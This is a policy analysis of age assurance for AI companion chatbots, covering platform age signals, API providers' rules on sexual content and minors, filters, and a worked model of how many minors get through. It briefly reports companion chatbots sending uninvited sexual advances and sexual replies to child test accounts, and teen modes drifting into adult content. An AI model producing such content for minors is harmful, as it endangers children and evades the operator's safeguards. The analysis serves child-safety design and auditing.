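Google's age signal for Android apps has spread quickly. It went live for users in Brazil on 17 March 2026 and later for Texans who opened accounts after 28 May, according to Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)*. In July, Google (2026) opened it to all developers on its Play store and planned to cover users in Australia and Canada by mid-August and everyone else by the end of the year. Parents can share a child's age range with an app, and adults can share their own when the app asks. The signal can also include how an adult proved their age, such as with a digital ID, according to Google's *Understand age signals responses*.

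Under the October 2025 terms in Google's *Play Age Signals overview*, developers may use the age information they receive only to provide age-appropriate experiences in compliance with the law, and only in the app that requested it. Read literally, these terms could stop an operator from applying the age to the same user's account on its website, even though California will soon treat the operator as knowing the age there too. They could also stop the operator from passing the age band to its API provider. Google would need to clarify both points before the platform, API provider and operator could rely on one age record.

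Apple now shares age categories for new accounts in Utah and Louisiana as well as Texas, according to Help Net Security's *Apple blocks 18+ app downloads in select markets*. According to Loeb & Loeb's *App Store Age Verification Laws Trigger New Federal and State Children's Privacy* (2025), app-store laws also require developers to choose a suitable age category for their apps.

### What API providers allow

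API providers set their rules in contracts and usage policies. The main documents are OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) and Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025). Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* adds rules on content, and SpaceXSI (2026), the company behind Grok, publishes a policy that also covers developers.

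| Provider | Sexual conversation with adults | Rules on minors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No general ban, but bans sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content | Developers may not expose minors to sexual content or allow underage sexual role-play |
| Anthropic | Banned, including erotic chat | Minors may use an operator's product if it has extra safeguards |
| Google | Bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification, with possible exceptions | Apps may not target under-18s or be likely to attract them |
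| SpaceXSI | No general ban | Bans sexualising or exploiting children, with no specific duty to check users' ages |
| Mistral AI, on its own platform | No general ban | Bans child abuse material, with no specific rule on sexual chat with minors |

OpenAI's rules on minors also bind developers who build on its models, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse*. An operator could apparently offer adults sexual conversation without breaking a listed rule, though the model might refuse to write it. OpenAI requires prior approval for services that give other companies direct access to its models, but an ordinary companion app doesn't need that approval merely because it uses an OpenAI model.

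Google's broader rule prohibits an under-18 mode built on the Gemini API. It could also prohibit adults-only companions if they are "likely to be accessed" by children. The Australian survey found that 2% of children had used one, and Google's terms set no threshold for how many children would meet that test.

Anthropic allows products for minors and asks their operators for safeguards such as age verification, filtering and monitoring. It may also supply a child-safety system prompt, which it warns can fail. It periodically audits these operators and can suspend one with a persistently high rate of violations. The guidelines leave operators leeway, because they list measures that safeguards "may include", and Anthropic threatens suspension only after violations or a refusal to add safeguards on request. An operator with no age check and few detected violations might therefore never face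 a penalty.

### Tools that operators can use

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends sending a safety identifier, a code unique to one user, with each request. If the operator makes the code by hashing a username, OpenAI can trace repeated abuse to one account without learning who owns it. The identifier doesn't include the user's age.

OpenAI also offers a moderation tool with a category for sexual text involving people under 18. That category applies to the people described in the text, so it may miss a scene in which a 15-year-old user plays an adult. The operator has to block sexual text for any user it knows to be a minor, whatever the characters' ages.

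A newer classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, fits this problem better. Anyone can download it, and the operator gives it a rule as text, so the operator can apply a strict rule to teenagers and a looser one to adults without training two filters. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces written rules for the classifier on graphic sexual content and romantic role-play. OpenAI calls these rules a starting point and gives no error rates for them.

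OpenAI's principles for how its models should treat teenagers call for extra care with romantic role-play. According to its *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, OpenAI has applied teen protections to users who give an age under 18 at sign-up and through parental controls. When a teenager uses the same model through another company's companion app, OpenAI doesn't have this information unless the operator supplies it.

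### When the operator hosts its own model

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own servers also takes on the API provider's role, so no outside company checks the text. Mistral AI's policy expressly excludes its open-source models and models run on a customer's or partner's infrastructure.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which applies to downloadable models, forbids using them for illegal distribution of material to minors, including a failure to use "legally required age-gating". The *Use Policy* for Llama 3 has the same clause, which requires age checks only where the law already does. Meta doesn't receive the text that a model generates on someone else's server, so it relies on people to report violations. Its terms for models it hosts are stricter and require every end user to be at least 18, according to a copy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies.

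This gap matters because many companion models don't come from a commercial supplier. At each of the four companies in eSafety's inquiry, the operator or community developers made about a third or more of the models, though an outside company may host some of these models.

Stricter contracts could widen the gap in supervision, because if API providers ban all sexual content, operators that sell it have a reason to move to models that no outside company supervises. A provider that allowed sexual content for verified adults, on strict conditions, might protect more minors than one that banned it, though it would have to accept some failures on its own service.

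### A simple model of exposure

The number of minors who receive sexual content depends on four things:

Minors exposed = minors who try × chance of admission × chance of not being re-detected × chance that the chatbot produces sexual content

Here, admission means that a minor gets the version minors should not have. Re-detection counts only if it comes before the first sexual exchange, because detecting a minor a month later shortens the exposure but doesn't prevent it.

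The values below are illustrative, not measured. They describe 1,000 minors who try to use a companion in a year.

| Design | Admission | Not re-detected | Sexual content | Minors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration only | 95% | 100% | 80% | 760 |
| Face check only | 12% | 100% | 80% | 96 |
| Layered checks, adult content off by default | 6% | 80% | 80% | 38, plus any in the restricted version |
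| No sexual content for anyone | 100% | 100% | 5% | 50 |

The 12% for the face check is based on the assumptions that the software wrongly passes 2% of minors and that 10% can get an adult to take the selfie. The estimate for the layered design is based on the same 12% and the assumption that only half the minors try to turn adult content on.

Halving the share of minors with a willing adult would reduce the face check's total from 96 to 55, while halving the software's errors would reduce it only to 87.

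The estimate for the layered design must also count minors who never reach the adult version but use the restricted one. If the restricted version's filter fails for 5% of them, as under the ban, about 48 more minors receive sexual content, bringing the total to 86. With equally good filters, banning sexual content for everyone protects more minors. The layered design does at least as well as the ban only if the restricted version's filter fails for no more than about 1.2% of the minors using it.

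That lower rate may be achievable. A company with one filter for everyone will get complaints from adults whenever the filter is too strict, and may loosen it. If verified adults can leave the restricted version, the operator can tolerate more false alarms in that version. The operator could also run it on a separate model that was never trained to write sexual scenes.

### Tries and layers that fail together

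The face-check figures above assume one attempt per minor. If a 17-year-old tries five services, each with the 1.7% false acceptance rate of NIST's best algorithm, and the results are independent, the chance of passing at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.017)⁵ ≈ 8.2%

But a teenager shows the same face at every check, so the results are correlated. Suppose instead that 2% of 17-year-olds look old enough to pass 85% of the time, and the rest never pass. The average pass rate for one attempt is still 1.7%, but after five attempts only 2.0% have passed. The real figure is probably between 2.0% and 8.2%. Differences in software and lighting between services would raise it.

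Dependence helps the operator in that example, but it does the opposite when the operator adds layers. Suppose a platform signal, an age check and an age-prediction system each miss 10% of minors. If their errors are independent, only one minor in 1,000 gets past all three:

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of minors use a parent's phone and verified account. The platform sends an adult signal, the operator has a genuine adult's check on record, and a system like OpenAI's no longer predicts the user's age after verification. One borrowed account has defeated all three layers, and the total becomes:

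0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 5.1%

That is about 50 times the estimate for independent layers. Checking the same adult's records again would hardly change it. A live selfie before a sexual session could change it, because the result depends on who is holding the phone. A rule that suspends sexual features when the user mentions being 14 could also change it, because it depends on what the user writes.

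### Who should do what

Tech Policy Press expected companies and lawmakers to settle on a mix of parental controls, developer guardrails and age checks, but doubted that age-assurance laws would work well. The allocation below gives each task to the party best placed to do it.

| Party | Control | Finding behind it | Cost to adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Send an age band and the method that established it | Children often get past age checks with a false birthdate | Some adults must prove their age to Apple or Google |
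| API provider | Keep sexual content off unless the operator marks the user as a verified adult | Chai's hosting partner checked inputs but not outputs | The provider can link sexual requests to a coded account |
| API provider | Require age checks and filters by contract | Chub AI had neither a robust age check nor pornography filters | Some apps lose sexual features until they comply |
| Operator | Verify age before turning on sexual features | Nomi and Replika relied on the age users gave | Some adults lack documents or fail the check by mistake |
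| Operator | Repeat the check when there is a reason | About 9% of British children surveyed had used someone else's login | An occasional selfie |
| Operator | Filter every reply to unverified users | Replika users reported sexual advances they had not invited | More false alarms for adults who don't verify |
| Operator | Report incidents | None of four operators gave eSafety a standard error rate | Staff may read some private conversations |
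| Operator | Pay for an outside audit | Character.AI had extensive filters, but testers' child accounts received sexual replies | Slightly higher prices |

If the phone platform reports that a user is a minor, the operator can apply the under-18 rules at once, but if it reports an adult based on a typed birthdate, the operator should treat the user's age as unknown. The operator also needs a separate age check on its website.

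#### An adult setting in the API

The API provider's setting could relax the filter only for requests marked "verified adult." When a user asks for sexual features, the operator verifies their age, then adds the marker and the user's coded identifier to their requests. If the operator forgets the marker, the filter stays strict, so the mistake blocks an adult instead of exposing a child.

An operator could cheat by marking everyone as an adult. The contract should require approval before an operator can use the marker, and let the provider inspect a sample of age-check records. Parts of this already exist. Google may review apps that choose looser safety settings, OpenAI has safety identifiers, and Anthropic audits organisations that serve minors. None of the three companies' published terms combines these into an adult setting for each user.

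The setting should determine which model and filter handle the conversation, because an instruction in the character's description is too weak. When Grok's companion for teenagers drifted into sexual content, it also began to reply in the adult companions' voices, according to Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*.

#### Checks that fall on fewer adults

Operators can reduce the burden of age checks by verifying only people who want sexual features. Suppose an app has 10,000 adult users and 4,000 of them want these features. At the 3% false rejection rate from Australia's trial, the check would wrongly reject 120 adults, compared with 300 if the operator verified everyone.

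The operator should also limit re-checks. At a challenge age of 25, Idemia's face algorithm sent 14% of adults to a second check. At that rate, monthly selfies from all 4,000 adults would require about 560 of them to show their documents again each month. If the operator asked for a selfie only after a warning sign, such as a new device or a stated age under 18, and 5% of the adults showed one each month, it would take 200 selfies a month and send about 28 people to a second check.

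The operator also has to act when it learns that a user may be underage. Chai told eSafety that it took no action when it found users below its minimum age, while the other three companies said they suspended or banned such accounts. Suspending only the sexual features would be a milder first response, which matters because an adult may type "I'm 14" while playing a character.

#### Reports and audits

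The operator should report to the regulator and the API provider each confirmed sexual reply to a known minor and each "verified adult" who turns out to be a child. It should also publish the share of minors' accounts that received sexual content, not only the share of all replies that were sexual, which is the figure Meta published.

Auditors can look for failures that the operator's own count may miss. They would need about 300 independent conversations without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and some of them should be as long as real companion chats. Auditors should also check the real ages of a random sample of verified users. The contracts have to permit this work, because Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid unauthorised attempts to get around their safeguards.

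### Can small operators afford this?

eSafety accepts that operators may lack the skills, money or staff to test every model they use. But a small company can buy most of these controls or get them from its suppliers, and the costs depend mainly on how many adults use sexual features.

Suppose an app has 10,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month, or $1.2 million a year in total. If 4,000 of them verify their age at $2 each, and 200 take another check each month at the same price, the checks cost $12,800 in the first year, about 1% of revenue. An audit is harder for a small company to afford because much of its cost doesn't depend on the company's size. A $60,000 audit would cost 5% of this app's revenue. These prices are assumptions, and they exclude the computing cost of filtering every reply.

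Shared components would reduce the cost of the audit. If fifty operators use the same API provider's adult setting, one auditor can test that setting for all of them and then examine only what each operator has added. Operators can also use OpenAI's teen rules for free, including with models they host themselves. A self-hosting operator would still pay more for its audit, because nobody else has tested its combination of model and filter.

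An operator that can't afford age verification can avoid needing it by leaving sexual features off. It would still need a filter, and it might lose most of its customers if it sells mainly sexual role-play. That would be a serious loss for the company and the adults who use it, but it is a weak reason to let the company offer the riskiest feature with the fewest safeguards.

### Is a ban for everyone simpler?

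A ban removes the need to decide who may have sexual conversations, so an operator doesn't have to collect adults' documents for that purpose. In the model above, the ban also exposed fewer minors than the layered design when both used the same filter.

The effect of a ban depends on how well the operator enforces it, as Character.AI's failures in 2025 showed. If a filter failed for 40% of the 1,000 minors in the example, 400 would receive sexual content, more than four times as many as with the face check. A ban therefore needs the same output filters, incident reports and audits as the layered design.

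A ban also denies all adults a lawful activity, and some will move to services with weaker controls, which minors may find too. A ban makes most sense for an operator that sells friendship or general role-play and has little to gain from sexual content. It may not last at a company that sells sexual conversation. Luka partly reversed Replika's ban the month after imposing it.
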